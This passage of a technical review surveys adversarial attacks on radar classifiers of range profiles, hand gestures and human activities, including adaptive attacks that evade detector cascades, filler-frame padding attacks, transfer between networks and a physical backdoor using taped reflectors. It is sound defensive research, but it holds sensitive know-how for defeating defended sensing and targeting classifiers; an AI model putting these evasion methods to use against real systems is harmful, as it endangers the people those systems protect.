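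A real autoencoder does something more complicated than resetting cells, but an attacker can compute gradients through it as through any other network. If it includes a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. The autoencoder may also add weaknesses, since a perturbation can cause it to rebuild the wrong profile. *Adversarial purification using random encoding networks*, a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology, says that many defences that filter out perturbations struggle once the attacker knows both the classifier and the filter.

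Detectors have a different weakness. The threshold has to let nearly all clean profiles through. If it passes 95 per cent of them, an attacker needs a misclassified profile that is no stranger than the strangest of those, and range profiles vary so much with angle that this may not be hard. The attacker adds the detector's score to the objective. Against a cascade like the one from 2026, the whole problem becomes

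maximise L(f(D(x + η)), y) − λ · max(0, s(x + η) − τ), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

where s(x + η) is the score that the detector gives the perturbed profile. The second term is zero as long as the detector accepts the profile and grows once it does not. The attacker raises λ until the perturbed profiles pass.

Combining several stages does not remove the problem. If each of three stages let through 45 per cent of attacks and their failures were independent, only 9.1 per cent would pass all three, which is very close to the 2026 result. Three mediocre defences could therefore look strong against attacks that were not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker searches for one perturbation that passes every stage, so the stages do not act as three independent chances to stop it.

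Adaptive attacks have overturned many published claims in image classification. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence, so a standard package of attacks is not enough to test one.

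Neither range-profile study reports an adaptive attack in its abstract. Shen and colleagues list FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack, but PGD would count as adaptive only if they had computed its gradients through the autoencoder and included the detector's score. The omission matters less for the contrastive method because its protection lies entirely in the network's weights. PGD run anew on the trained network, with enough steps and several starting points, would come close to an adaptive test, but the contrastive study's abstract does not name the attacks used. Gao and colleagues warn that adversarial training in general does not withstand such a second attack on the trained network.

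An aircraft would probably not know a foreign radar's defence in such detail. The transferred perturbations are closer to that situation, and the cascade might do well against them. But a defence that depends on secrecy fails if somebody captures or copies the equipment, and the defender cannot easily tell when that has happened.

An attacker who knows which attack a classifier was trained against may be able to evade the defence by using a different one. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that a few artificial scattering centres placed on radar images of vehicles still fooled a network adversarially trained with PGD. A range-profile classifier adversarially trained with FGSM, which changes every cell slightly, may be similarly vulnerable to a few strong pulses like those Du and colleagues used.

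### Related defences from 2025 and 2026

No other defence of range-profile classifiers against adversarial perturbations seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. More of the recent work on range profiles concerns ordinary jamming, which is not tailored to the classifier. Besides Sun and colleagues and *JointHRRP-Net*, *Robust Radar HRRP Recognition under Non-uniform Jamming* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses jamming, with a network designed for several jammers whose combined power is spread unevenly across the radar's band.

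The design closest to the 2026 cascade comes from radio communications. *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* puts an autoencoder with a built-in anomaly check in front of a standard classifier. The autoencoder calculates a threshold from the statistics of its compressed code to find anomalies, then keeps only a limited number of the code's values. The framework does not require knowledge of the type of attack, but an attacker who knew the framework could still compute perturbations through it.

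*MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with more sensors. The network identifies targets for anti-ship missiles from radar, infrared and electronic support data (signals the target transmits), with a separate branch for each. Its adversarial training uses a momentum-based variant of BIM, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The network scored 0.8531 on an index that combines classification quality, resistance to interference and speed. This was well above the scores of the models it was compared with, but the index does not isolate how much the adversarial training contributed. Extra sensors could help where retraining alone does not, because a pulse that alters the radar data leaves the infrared data unchanged. An attacker would have to mislead the fused decision through the radar branch alone or alter the other inputs as well.

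## Gesture recognition under four levels of attacker knowledge

An aircraft's operators would seldom know much about the classifier in a foreign radar, yet the studies of range profiles give few figures for how an attack weakens as the attacker knows less. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) give clearer figures for hand gestures in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*. They attacked networks that recognise gestures by radar, and repeated each attack under four assumptions about what the attacker knows. The group, mostly at Ghent University in Belgium, was interested in smart homes, where a swipe of the hand might turn on a light.

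The experiments used 2,347 recordings of nine people making six gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left, swiping right, thumb up and thumb down. According to imec, the Belgian research institute that hosts the data, the radar had a centre frequency of 77 GHz. At that frequency the wavelength is 3.9 mm, and a hand moving towards the radar at 1 m/s shifts the echo's frequency by about 510 Hz.

### Range-Doppler frames

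The networks in this study take a sequence of range-Doppler frames instead of a spectrogram. Each frame maps echo strength against distance and speed at one moment. To make each frame, the radar transmits a rapid series of chirps. As *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* explains, a Fourier transform within each chirp's echo separates the reflections by distance, and a second transform across the frame's chirps separates them by speed.

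A spectrogram has no distance axis. If a hand and a shoulder move at the same speed at the same moment, a spectrogram adds their echoes into one value, even if the hand is half a metre closer to the radar. In a range-Doppler frame, the two echoes appear in different places. Summing each frame along the distance axis and placing the resulting columns side by side would give a rough spectrogram, so a sequence of frames contains most of the information in a spectrogram, plus the distances.

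It is also much larger. A network receives 50 frames of 80 by 126 values each, or 504,000 values in total, about 31 times as many as in a 128 by 128 spectrogram. By the estimate used for range profiles, an attacker's advantage over random noise would be a factor of about 570 here, compared with about 100 for the spectrogram.

Imec's figures imply 15 frames a second, so the 50 frames last about 3.3 seconds. The average gesture takes 2.16 seconds, or about 32 frames. Ozbulak and colleagues filled the remaining frames with copies of one median frame, calculated from all the recordings so that it would not favour any gesture. They cut recordings longer than 50 frames to the middle 50.

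They trained three networks on this input. The smallest is a three-dimensional convolutional network (3D-CNN) with about 650,000 parameters, whose filters slide along distance, speed and time. The second, a version of ResNeXt, is a much deeper convolutional network with 8.1 million parameters. The third applies convolutions to each frame separately and passes the results to an LSTM, a recurrent layer that tracks how they change over time.

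### Splitting the data by person

To test an attacker who lacks the training data, the researchers split the recordings by person. They trained one version of each network on four people (1,050 recordings) and another on the other five (1,297 recordings). An attacker can then compute a perturbation on the first version and try it on the second.

This gives four positions for the attacker:

- The attacker has the trained network itself, including its weights.
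- The attacker knows the network's design but not its weights, and trains a copy on other people's gestures.
- The attacker has the training data but not the design, and trains a different kind of network on them.
- The attacker has neither, and trains a different kind of network on other people's gestures.

Dividing the data by person also made the task harder for the networks. On people they had not trained on, the 3D-CNN classified 74 per cent of the test gestures correctly, ResNeXt 72 per cent and the LSTM network 67 per cent. Some of the attacks' successes could therefore be ordinary mistakes. But every attack in the study was targeted at a specific wrong gesture, and networks that misclassify 26 to 33 per cent of clean recordings would choose that gesture only about 5 to 7 per cent of the time.

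Even the hardest setting for the attacker is fairly generous. The same radar recorded both groups of people making the same six gestures, whereas somebody attacking a commercial product would have to collect recordings with their own equipment. On the other hand, the two training groups together include all nine people, so the network under attack had trained on any recording that was new to the attacker's network. It was probably more confident about those recordings than about unfamiliar ones, which would make the success rates slightly too low.

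### Success rates for the two standard attacks

Ozbulak and colleagues used BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and made 1,000 attempts for each pair of networks. The table gives their 2021 results for the two convolutional networks, along with those of a third attack that alters only the filler frames.

| What the attacker has | Computed on | Tested on | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Filler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
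| Trained network | 3D-CNN | the same network | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| | ResNeXt | the same network | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Design only | 3D-CNN | 3D-CNN | 79% | 54% | 68% |
| | ResNeXt | ResNeXt | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Training data only | 3D-CNN | ResNeXt | 35% | 30% | 48% |
| | ResNeXt | 3D-CNN | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Neither | 3D-CNN | ResNeXt | 30% | 21% | 41% |
| | ResNeXt | 3D-CNN | 19% | 18% | 25% |

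With full access, the two standard attacks almost always succeeded with small perturbations. On the 3D-CNN, the median BIM perturbation had an L₂ norm of 0.79. Spread evenly over the 504,000 input values, this is a change of about 0.001 per value, or a quarter of one grey level (0.004) in the stored image.

Attacks lose most of their effectiveness at the first step away from full access. Knowing only the design still gave 79 per cent on the 3D-CNN, but 35 per cent on ResNeXt. The decline is slower after that, and an attacker who lacks the training data as well as the design loses between 5 and 9 percentage points with BIM. Knowing the design helps a lot against the 3D-CNN and little against ResNeXt, so the value of each piece of knowledge is not fixed.

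The LSTM network was no more robust. Perturbations computed on the convolutional networks fooled it 35 to 38 per cent of the time with BIM when the attacker had its training data, and 24 to 26 per cent of the time when the attacker had neither its training data nor its design. Later studies have measured how well attacks transfer between spectrogram networks, and how well targeted attacks transfer between networks that identify people by their gait.

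The black-box figures are harder to interpret because the researchers describe their perturbation sizes as the smallest that changed the attacked network's prediction. This suggests they checked that network's predictions as they increased the perturbation. An attacker who could not see those predictions would have to guess when to stop.

### One second to compute

Carlini-Wagner is usually the stronger attack, but in every pairing of the convolutional networks it succeeded less often than BIM. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this mainly to a time limit. They assumed an attacker who intercepts the frames on their way to the classifier and must not cause a noticeable delay, so they allowed one second of computation per recording. On their graphics processor, that was enough for about 200 steps of BIM on the 3D-CNN but only 72 of Carlini-Wagner.

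The two methods use those steps differently. BIM moves the values by 0.0015 at every step in whichever direction helps the attack, and does not minimize the total change. Carlini-Wagner has to shrink the perturbation while also raising the score of the chosen gesture. The researchers set its margin κ to 20, so the attack continues until the chosen gesture's raw score is 20 points above every other gesture's, which corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one. Reaching that margin with a minimal change takes a long search, which the 72-step limit often cuts short. When Carlini-Wagner succeeded on the 3D-CNN with full access, its median perturbation had a smaller L₂ norm than BIM's (0.50 against 0.79), but it changed individual values by up to 0.02, compared with 0.003 for BIM.

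The time limit restricts attacks on large networks more. ResNeXt takes seven to nine times as long as the 3D-CNN to classify a recording. If computing its gradients takes proportionally longer, an attacker can run 20 to 30 steps of BIM or about ten of Carlini-Wagner in one second. The LSTM network is slower still. BIM perturbations computed on one version of it misled the other version only 13 per cent of the time, which the researchers again attribute to the time limit.

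The 18 to 30 per cent in the attacker's hardest position therefore partly reflects the speed of one processor, as Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker with faster hardware or more time would probably do better, though the perturbations would also be larger. When the attacker had only the training data, successful BIM perturbations from ResNeXt were about a tenth the size of those from the 3D-CNN (L₂ norms of 0.24 and 2.24), which may explain some of ResNeXt's poor transfer.

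### Changing only the filler frames

An attacker can avoid the time limit by preparing the perturbation in advance. Ozbulak and colleagues did this with a padding attack, which alters only the filler after the gesture.

The attack begins with 50 copies of the median frame. For a gesture that lasts 30 frames, it uses frames 31 to 50 of this pattern as filler, runs the network, and follows the gradient to raise the score of the chosen wrong gesture. At each step it changes only the three frames that it has altered least so far. This rule spread the changes evenly, and no value moved by more than about three grey levels. Without it, the changes were concentrated in a few frames and did not reliably change the network's prediction.

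With full access, the padding attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time on the 3D-CNN and 74 per cent on ResNeXt. Without full access, its success rate ranged from 25 to 68 per cent, and it beat BIM in most of those pairings. It needed larger perturbations, with a median L₂ norm of 3.34 on the 3D-CNN, about four times that of BIM. The LSTM results support the explanation that time had limited BIM. In attacks between the LSTM's two versions, the padding attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time and BIM 13 per cent, although the padding attack's perturbation was 12 times as large.

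Long gestures can resist the attack because they leave little or no filler to alter. Drumming averages 2.92 seconds and shaking 3.03, which leaves about five or six filler frames out of 50, and both vary by nearly a second either way. If the durations follow a normal distribution, about a third of these recordings fill all 50 frames. These would make up 11 per cent of the whole data set and account for most of the 16 per cent of cases in which the attack on the 3D-CNN failed. A left swipe, at 1.6 seconds, leaves more than half the input as filler.

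The researchers say a pattern needs to be computed only once. But their success rates come from 1,000 separate optimisations, so those rates may be for patterns fitted to individual recordings rather than one pattern reused on many.

The attack also depends on a design choice that a developer could easily reverse. The software rather than the radar adds the filler frames, so it could overwrite the altered ones with fresh copies of the median frame immediately before classifying. A live system might instead cut a fixed stretch out of a continuous recording, so the frames around the gesture would show the actual room. An attacker could in principle send a signal into those frames while the user's hand was still, but Ozbulak and colleagues did not test this.

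### Which frames the perturbation falls on

The Carlini-Wagner attack changed some frames much more than others and left the filler frames nearly unchanged. Ozbulak and colleagues suspected that the network relied on the heavily altered frames.

To check, they replaced the frames of a recording one at a time with the median frame and measured how much the raw score for the correct gesture changed. The frames whose replacement changed the score most were also the ones the attack had altered most. Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of a network to show which parts of the input influenced its output, picked out the same frames.

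This is roughly what one would expect mathematically. If the loss is nearly linear, the perturbation with the smallest L₂ norm that raises it by a given amount is proportional to the gradient, so an attack that minimises the L₂ norm concentrates its changes on the most sensitive values. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it spreads its changes more evenly. The finding therefore reflects Carlini-Wagner's use of the L₂ norm as much as it reflects adversarial perturbations in general.

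Part of the agreement also comes from the test's design. The filler frames are already copies of the median frame, so replacing one changes nothing, and its measured importance is exactly zero. A plot over all 50 frames will therefore show high importance and large perturbations early on, and low values of both at the end, even if the two don't match within the gesture itself. The researchers present the match as plotted medians, but a correlation calculated over the gesture's own frames would be more convincing.

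The padding attack changes the network's answer by altering only frames that score zero on this measure, which makes the meaning of "important" less clear. Replacing a frame with a neutral one shows how much the network uses the frame's current content, but an attack depends on how the network would respond if the frame contained something else. The fourfold difference in size suggests that attacking through the filler frames is harder, but it is still possible.

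### From stored frames to a radar signal

Ozbulak and colleagues considered three points at which an attacker could alter the frames: as the system generates them, as it sends them to a server in the house, and just before the network classifies them. All three are digital attacks, because the attacker edits stored frames. An attacker with that access could also replace a thumb-up with an old recording of a swipe, so a small perturbation is worth the effort only if something else in the system checks the frames.

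The researchers kept the altered frames valid as images by confining the values to the range found in the real data, 0.31 to 0.83, and rounding them to whole grey levels. They note that other studies often neglect this. But a valid image may not correspond to an echo that a hand could produce. The study measures its perturbations in grey levels, so the radio energy they would require remains unknown.

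Timing is a larger obstacle. The one second of computing time starts once the attacker has a recording of the whole gesture, but an attacker transmitting a signal would have to send it while the hand was moving, before the later frames existed. A pattern prepared in advance removes the need to compute, but it would have to coincide with a gesture whose start and speed the attacker cannot know beforehand. Such an attacker does benefit from each frame coming from its own group of chirps, because a signal sent during one frame need not disturb the next. In a spectrogram, the windows overlap, so the same signal could affect several of them.

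In 2021 the researchers left for later work what happens when there are metal objects in the room, when the person carries something reflective, and when several people move at once.

Later experiments with real signals answer some of this, for different kinds of attack. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (2025), Bi, Singha and colleagues taped aluminium squares 5 or 10 cm wide to people making hand gestures in front of a 76 to 81 GHz radar. They had first added altered recordings with false labels to the training data, so that the network learned to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the reflector was present. The attack worked 84 per cent of the time when they altered the eight frames of each training recording that mattered most to the classifier, and 57 per cent when they altered the first eight, so knowing which frames matter helps an attacker.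 The experiment did not test whether a reflector could mislead a network trained on clean data.

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) reproduced whole activities in the radio channel, using Wi-Fi signals instead of a radar. They recorded a real event and then switched the elements of a reflecting panel so that a Wi-Fi receiver measured nearly the same thing. When they calibrated the panel through an eavesdropping antenna, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58 per cent of the fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They contrast this with adversarial perturbations, which stay close to the true measurement and exploit a weakness in the classifier. A faithful reproduction would deceive even a perfect classifier. The method assumes that nobody moves during the attack,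 so it can make an empty room look occupied, but it has not been shown to turn one person's left swipe into a right swipe.

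## Spectrograms against cadence-velocity diagrams

Ozbulak and colleagues varied what the attacker knew but kept the form of the input fixed. Czerkawski and colleagues tested how much the form of the input matters by training the same two networks on spectrograms and on cadence-velocity diagrams of the same recordings, then attacking both. They presented the results at a radar conference in 2022.

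The 1,752 recordings show people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. Fioranelli, Shah and colleagues (2019) released them at the University of Glasgow as *Radar signatures of human activities*, for research on assisted living. *The Human Activity Radar Challenge* (Yang, Le Kernec and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection in more detail. The 5.8 GHz radar sent 1,000 pulses a second, and 72 people aged 21 to 98 took part in eight rooms. Walking recordings last ten seconds and the others five.

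Czerkawski and colleagues used half of the recordings for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They kept the proportions of the six activities the same in each part, but did not keep each person's recordings together in one part. With about 24 recordings per person, nearly everybody in the test set must also have appeared in the training set, so the accuracies probably overstate how well the networks would do on new people. The test set has about 438 recordings, so an accuracy near 87 per cent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between networks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

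Both networks, A and B, are convolutional, and A is larger. Their spectrogram input keeps the real and imaginary parts of the short-time Fourier transform as separate channels, so it includes phase and has 32,768 values. Czerkawski and colleagues trained each network in four ways: with standard training, on PGD examples, on recordings shifted slightly in time, and on both. They measured accuracy on clean test recordings, under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each input value by at most 0.1, and under the worst of a set of small time shifts.

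| Network and training | Spectrogram, clean | Spectrogram, attacked | Spectrogram, shifted | Cadence-velocity, clean | Cadence-velocity, attacked | Cadence-velocity, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 86% | 0% | 76% | 88% | 58% | 85% |
| A, adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| A, time shifts | 91% | 4% | 84% | 88% | 54% | 85% |
| A, both | 90% | 32% | 81% | 87% | 81% | 83% |
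| B, ordinary | 89% | 0% | 77% | 85% | 27% | 86% |
| B, adversarial | 84% | 40% | 78% | 87% | 80% | 86% |
| B, time shifts | 78% | 0% | 70% | 87% | 62% | 83% |
| B, both | 84% | 35% | 74% | 88% | 81% | 86% |

### Shifts in time and in speed

A person at home can start moving at any point in a radar recording, so a classifier's prediction should stay the same if the recording begins slightly earlier or later. With ordinary training on spectrograms, the worst shift lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 and 12 points. In one recording of a person picking up an object, network A's prediction changed to sitting down at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps and changed back in between. Network B classified that recording correctly at every shift.

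Czerkawski and colleagues put one time step at about 4 milliseconds, or 8 for longer recordings, which looks too small. They stretched each recording to 148 steps and cropped it to 128. Dividing by 148 gives 34 milliseconds a step for a five-second recording and 68 for a ten-second one. The largest shift, 20 steps, would then be between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds and push about 14 per cent of the recording out of view.

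The stretching also spreads the movement over 16 per cent more columns than in the clean test, even in a recording with no shift. This would explain why, in the table, network B with cadence-velocity input scores slightly higher on the worst shift (86 per cent) than on clean recordings (85 per cent). Some of the loss on spectrograms may therefore come from the change of scale.

Shifts in Doppler frequency had a larger effect. When Czerkawski and colleagues shifted the spectrogram of a person picking up an object in either direction along the Doppler axis, both networks classified it as walking with high confidence. One row of the spectrogram corresponds to about 0.2 m/s at this radar's wavelength, so the largest shift they tried, ten rows, changes the velocity of every moving part by about 2 m/s. A person whose whole body moves at that speed is usually walking, so the prediction is somewhat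 reasonable. But it means the networks recognise walking mostly by its average speed and hardly by the pattern of the limbs. Czerkawski and colleagues point out that they could therefore miss somebody walking on a treadmill.

The networks scored walking higher when Czerkawski and colleagues shifted the spectrogram in one direction than in the other, which may mean that the volunteers walked away from the radar more often than towards it. The networks were more likely to predict sitting down for motion away from the radar and standing up for motion towards it. Shifting the spectrogram in time changed the scores for walking and falling the most. Czerkawski and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on the moment when the target starts to move. If so, the networks could misclassify a recording of someone already walking.

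### From 86 per cent to zero

Under the 20-step attack, the ordinarily trained spectrogram networks misclassified every test recording, even though they had trained on inputs with added random noise as strong as the signal. Networks trained on time shifts did little better, classifying only 4 and 0 per cent of the recordings correctly.

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 20 per cent for network A and 40 per cent for network B, but lowered clean accuracy by 7 and 5 points. It also lowered network A's accuracy under time shifts from 76 to 58 per cent. Adding time shifts to the adversarial training restored network A's clean accuracy and raised its accuracy under attack to 32 per cent. The smaller network B gained nothing from the combination. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity to learn from shifted recordings.

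Perturbations also transferred between the two networks. Those computed on an ordinarily trained B reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained A to 39 per cent, and those computed on A reduced B's to 41 per cent. These error rates are higher than the 28 to 35 per cent success rate of the Ghent gesture attacks in a similar setting, but here any wrong answer counted as a success. Perturbations from networks trained on time shifts transferred best, leaving accuracies of 24 and 25 per cent, possibly because such networks rely on patterns that do not depend on exact position, which another network is more likely to share.

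Adversarially trained networks resisted transferred perturbations better. Network A, trained on both PGD examples and time shifts, was 86 per cent accurate when the perturbations came from an ordinarily trained network B, and 69 per cent accurate when B was adversarially trained. An attacker who guesses that the defender used adversarial training can therefore improve the attack by adversarially training the network that generates the perturbations.

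### Why discarding phase tolerates time shifts

If s[n] are the values in one row of the spectrogram at N successive times, the Fourier transform behind the cadence-velocity diagram is

C[k] = Σₙ s[n] · exp(−j2πkn/N)

The diagram keeps only |C[k]|, the strength with which the row repeats k times per recording. If the row moves m steps later, each s[n] becomes s[n − m], and the sum becomes

C′[k] = C[k] · exp(−j2πkm/N)

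The extra factor has magnitude 1, so |C′[k]| = |C[k]| for every k. Suppose an arm swings eight times during a recording of 128 steps. Shifting the recording by four steps turns the phase of C[8] by a quarter of a cycle and changes the values all along the spectrogram row, but the cadence-velocity diagram stays the same.

This holds exactly only if whatever leaves one end of the recording re-enters at the other. In a real shift, new moments come into view and old ones leave, so the diagram changes a little, which is consistent with network A's small loss of about 3 points in the table. A shift in Doppler frequency moves every row of the diagram up or down, just as it does in the spectrogram, so the diagram offers no such protection against it. Czerkawski and colleagues report Doppler-shift results only for spectrograms.

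A cadence-velocity diagram discards the order of events but still records whether motion is towards or away from the radar. This gives networks a way to distinguish sitting down from standing up, which are roughly each other's reversal, because reversing a movement also reverses its direction. Clean accuracy was about the same as with spectrograms. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats the two formats as established alternatives for recognising human movement, but recent deep-learning work has mostly used spectrograms, on the principle that a network should receive as much information as possible and learn which parts to use. Czerkawski and colleagues argue that a large network given all this information also learns patterns that happen to work on one dataset and are easy to attack.

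Their cadence-velocity results support this. With ordinary training, networks A and B kept 58 and 27 per cent accuracy under the attack that had reduced the spectrogram networks to zero. With adversarial training, they kept 81 and 80 per cent and lost at most one percentage point of clean accuracy. Transferred perturbations had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 77 and 86 per cent in all 32 pairings of target and source.

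Hidden gradients commonly make a defence look better than it is. In that case, perturbations transferred from another network often do more harm than those computed on the defended network. Here the direct attack was always stronger, so these numbers show no sign of that problem.

### Whether ±0.1 is the same attack

The comparison still depends on what the limit of 0.1 applies to, which the study does not make clear. Czerkawski and colleagues report transforming the spectrogram into a cadence-velocity diagram before feeding it to the network. The attacker could have altered either the finished diagram or the spectrogram, computing gradients back through the transform. If the attacker altered the spectrogram, both kinds of network faced the same limit on the same data.

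In the second case, the same number can represent very different amounts of signal. If the software uses the plain sum above without rescaling, the transform multiplies the energy of each row by 128. Typical values in the diagram are then about 11 times as large as those in the spectrogram, so a change of 0.1 matters correspondingly less. The diagram also has half as many values, since it replaces a real and an imaginary part with one magnitude. Relative to the signal's energy, the attacker is therefore allowed 1/256 of the energy allowed against the spectrogram, which could explain much of the apparent robustness.

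Other scalings would favour the attacker. The echo from walls and furniture does not change with time, so unless the radar filters it out, it appears at a cadence of zero. If the software divided each diagram by its largest value, this peak would become 1, and the values describing the movement could be smaller than 0.1. Czerkawski and colleagues do not state how they scaled either input, so one cannot tell which way the comparison is biased.

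Perturbing the diagram directly would also miss attacks that are easy to make on the spectrogram. Adding 0.1 to every value in one row stays within the spectrogram's limit, but it can change the row's zero-cadence value by 12.8, which is 128 times the diagram's limit. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020) describes the same problem in photographs, where a change that is small in the frequency components can be large in the pixels, and adversarial training on one representation does not give robustness in both. The 80 per cent accuracy of the adversarially trained cadence-velocity networks may likewise hold only for changes that are small in the diagram.

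There is also a reason to doubt that discarding phase stops an attacker who computes through the transform. Suppose a perturbation adds a small complex number d to C[k], at an angle ψ to it. The magnitude then changes by about

Δ|C[k]| ≈ |d| · cos ψ

Random noise has no preferred angle, so on average half of its energy changes only the phase, which the diagram discards. An attacker can choose ψ = 0 and lose none of the perturbation's energy this way. If the cadence-velocity networks really are harder to attack, the reason must be the features they learn from the diagram, because the transform alone reduces only random noise.

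The transform would not hinder the attacker either. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) advises designers of such defences to consider whether a transformation is differentiable and whether it is deterministic, because most white-box attacks need gradients. Taking the magnitude of a Fourier transform is deterministic, and it is differentiable except where the magnitude is zero, so an adaptive attacker of the kind discussed for range-profile defences could treat it as the first layer of the network. Speech research gives some hope that the right transformation can help. *WaveGuard* (2021) tested several, including one that discards a recording's phase and estimates it again, and found that some withstood adaptive attacks better than others.

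Czerkawski and colleagues also did not test whether a perturbation computed for a spectrogram network misleads a cadence-velocity network. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on music in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They altered spectrograms, which cut the accuracy of an image-style network from 81.9 to 12.1 per cent, then turned the altered spectrograms back into sound. On that sound, the accuracy of a different network that took the raw waveform fell from 78.3 to 27.9 per cent, so changing the representation gave little protection in that case.

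A fairer comparison would state the budget as a share of the original echo's energy, add the perturbation to that echo, and let each classifier process the result. Researchers in radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters by quirks in their signals, already state their budgets this way. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the accuracy of adversarially trained networks began to fall once the perturbation exceeded −27 dB, or 0.2 per cent of the signal's energy. A classifier that first converted the signal into a short-time Fourier image, a kind of spectrogram, was hardly affected over nearly the whole range tested, whereas spectrograms did badly at Strathclyde.

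### Nine natural corruptions

Most radars will meet poor recordings far more often than deliberate attacks. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, measured how networks cope with disturbances that nobody has optimised. They used nine, at three to five levels of severity each:

- Along the Doppler axis, they stretched or squeezed the spectrogram, shuffled neighbouring values, and reduced the frequency resolution.
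- Along the time axis, they stretched or squeezed it, dropped frames, changed the length of the Fourier window, and blanked out a continuous stretch.
- In intensity, they raised the background and added random noise.

They tried to keep the disturbances physically plausible. Stretched recordings of walking, for example, had to stay between 1.0 and 1.6 m/s.

They used two tasks. One was the Glasgow set of indoor activities that Czerkawski and colleagues had used, and the other came from a drowning-detection study in which a 77 GHz radar recorded people floating, struggling and swimming three different strokes. For each corruption, they summed a network's error rates over all severity levels and divided by the same sum for an ordinarily trained 18-layer residual network. The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the nine corruptions, so a value of 0.75 means about a quarter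 fewer errors than the baseline.

They then trained the residual network adversarially, using PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.1, the same settings as at Strathclyde. They also tried cadence-velocity input, image augmentation (random changes of contrast, crops and blur), audio augmentation (warping time and masking bands of time or frequency), and adversarial training combined with both augmentations.

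| Residual network | Indoor, clean accuracy | Indoor, corruption error | Swimming, clean accuracy | Swimming, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
| Cadence-velocity input | 93.5% | 1.30 | 78.5% | 1.71 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Image augmentation | 96.9% | 0.80 | 87.5% | 0.99 |
| Audio augmentation | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |
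| Combination | 93.8% | 0.79 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

Audio augmentation has the best single-method score on both tasks, but it had an advantage because it includes time masking, which is also one of the nine tests. On the swimming data, the network's error on that test fell to 0.18 of the baseline. Adversarial training's improvement is more impressive because it involved none of the nine corruptions and still reduced the error on all of them except time masking indoors.

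Maps of the input regions that most influenced the predictions suggest why the combined training helped. The ordinarily trained residual network relied partly on the empty background of the spectrogram, especially in the swimming task, where it used the background to recognise floating. After the combined training, its predictions depended more on the movement.

### Resistance to attack and resistance to corruption

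Cadence-velocity input did badly on time corruptions, which it might have been expected to handle. With indoor recordings, its errors on the four time corruptions were 1.4 to 2.1 times the baseline's, and with the swimming data they were up to 3.3 times as high. It did better on a raised background and added noise, where it cut errors on the indoor recordings to 0.28 and 0.49 of the baseline, respectively.

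The shift formula explains the difference. Moving a recording in time changes only the phases, but stretching it changes the cadences. If someone's arm speeds recur twice a second and the recording becomes 1.4 times as long, they recur about 1.4 times a second and their energy moves to another column of the diagram. Dropped frames break up regular patterns and create cadences that were not there. In the swimming task, the network also received only 20-frame pieces of each recording. If the frames follow each other without gaps, each piece lasts about 0.85 seconds, often less than one stroke, so there may be no repetition to measure.

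The two studies may not have used the same kind of diagram. Zhou and colleagues say that the transform loses no information because it is reversible, which is true only if one keeps the phase. If they kept it, their diagram would have lacked the tolerance to time shifts that Czerkawski and colleagues wanted.

Zhou and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so the relationship between resistance to attack and resistance to corruption has to be inferred from their study and the earlier Strathclyde one together. Adversarial training improved resistance to attack in the Strathclyde study and resistance to corruption in Zhou and colleagues' study. Cadence-velocity input was associated with better resistance to attack in the first and worse resistance to corruption in the second, but the studies used different networks. Only the Strathclyde table allows a direct comparison. There, adversarial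 training improved networks A and B against PGD, but it made A much worse against time shifts and left B about the same. Resistance to attack is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to corruption, and a designer would have to test for both.

### Fewer numbers for the classifier

A designer can discard much more than phase. *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors for classification of Drones and Birds* (Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues, 2026) reduces each spectrogram to five numbers that describe how its energy spreads over time and Doppler frequency. One of them, temporal entropy, measures how evenly the energy is distributed over the spectrogram's columns. Any reordering of the columns, not just a shift, leaves its value unchanged.

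The study used 119 spectrograms of drones, birds and plain reflectors from a 77 GHz radar. Noise was added to the raw signal before the spectrogram was computed, so it passed through the same processing as a real echo. A support vector machine classified 91.6 per cent correctly without added noise and 78.3 per cent when the noise had ten times the energy of the signal. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 91.6 to 83.1 per cent. Accuracy fell less than in the results of Zhou and colleagues because the classifiers appear to have been trained on data with the same noise as the test data.

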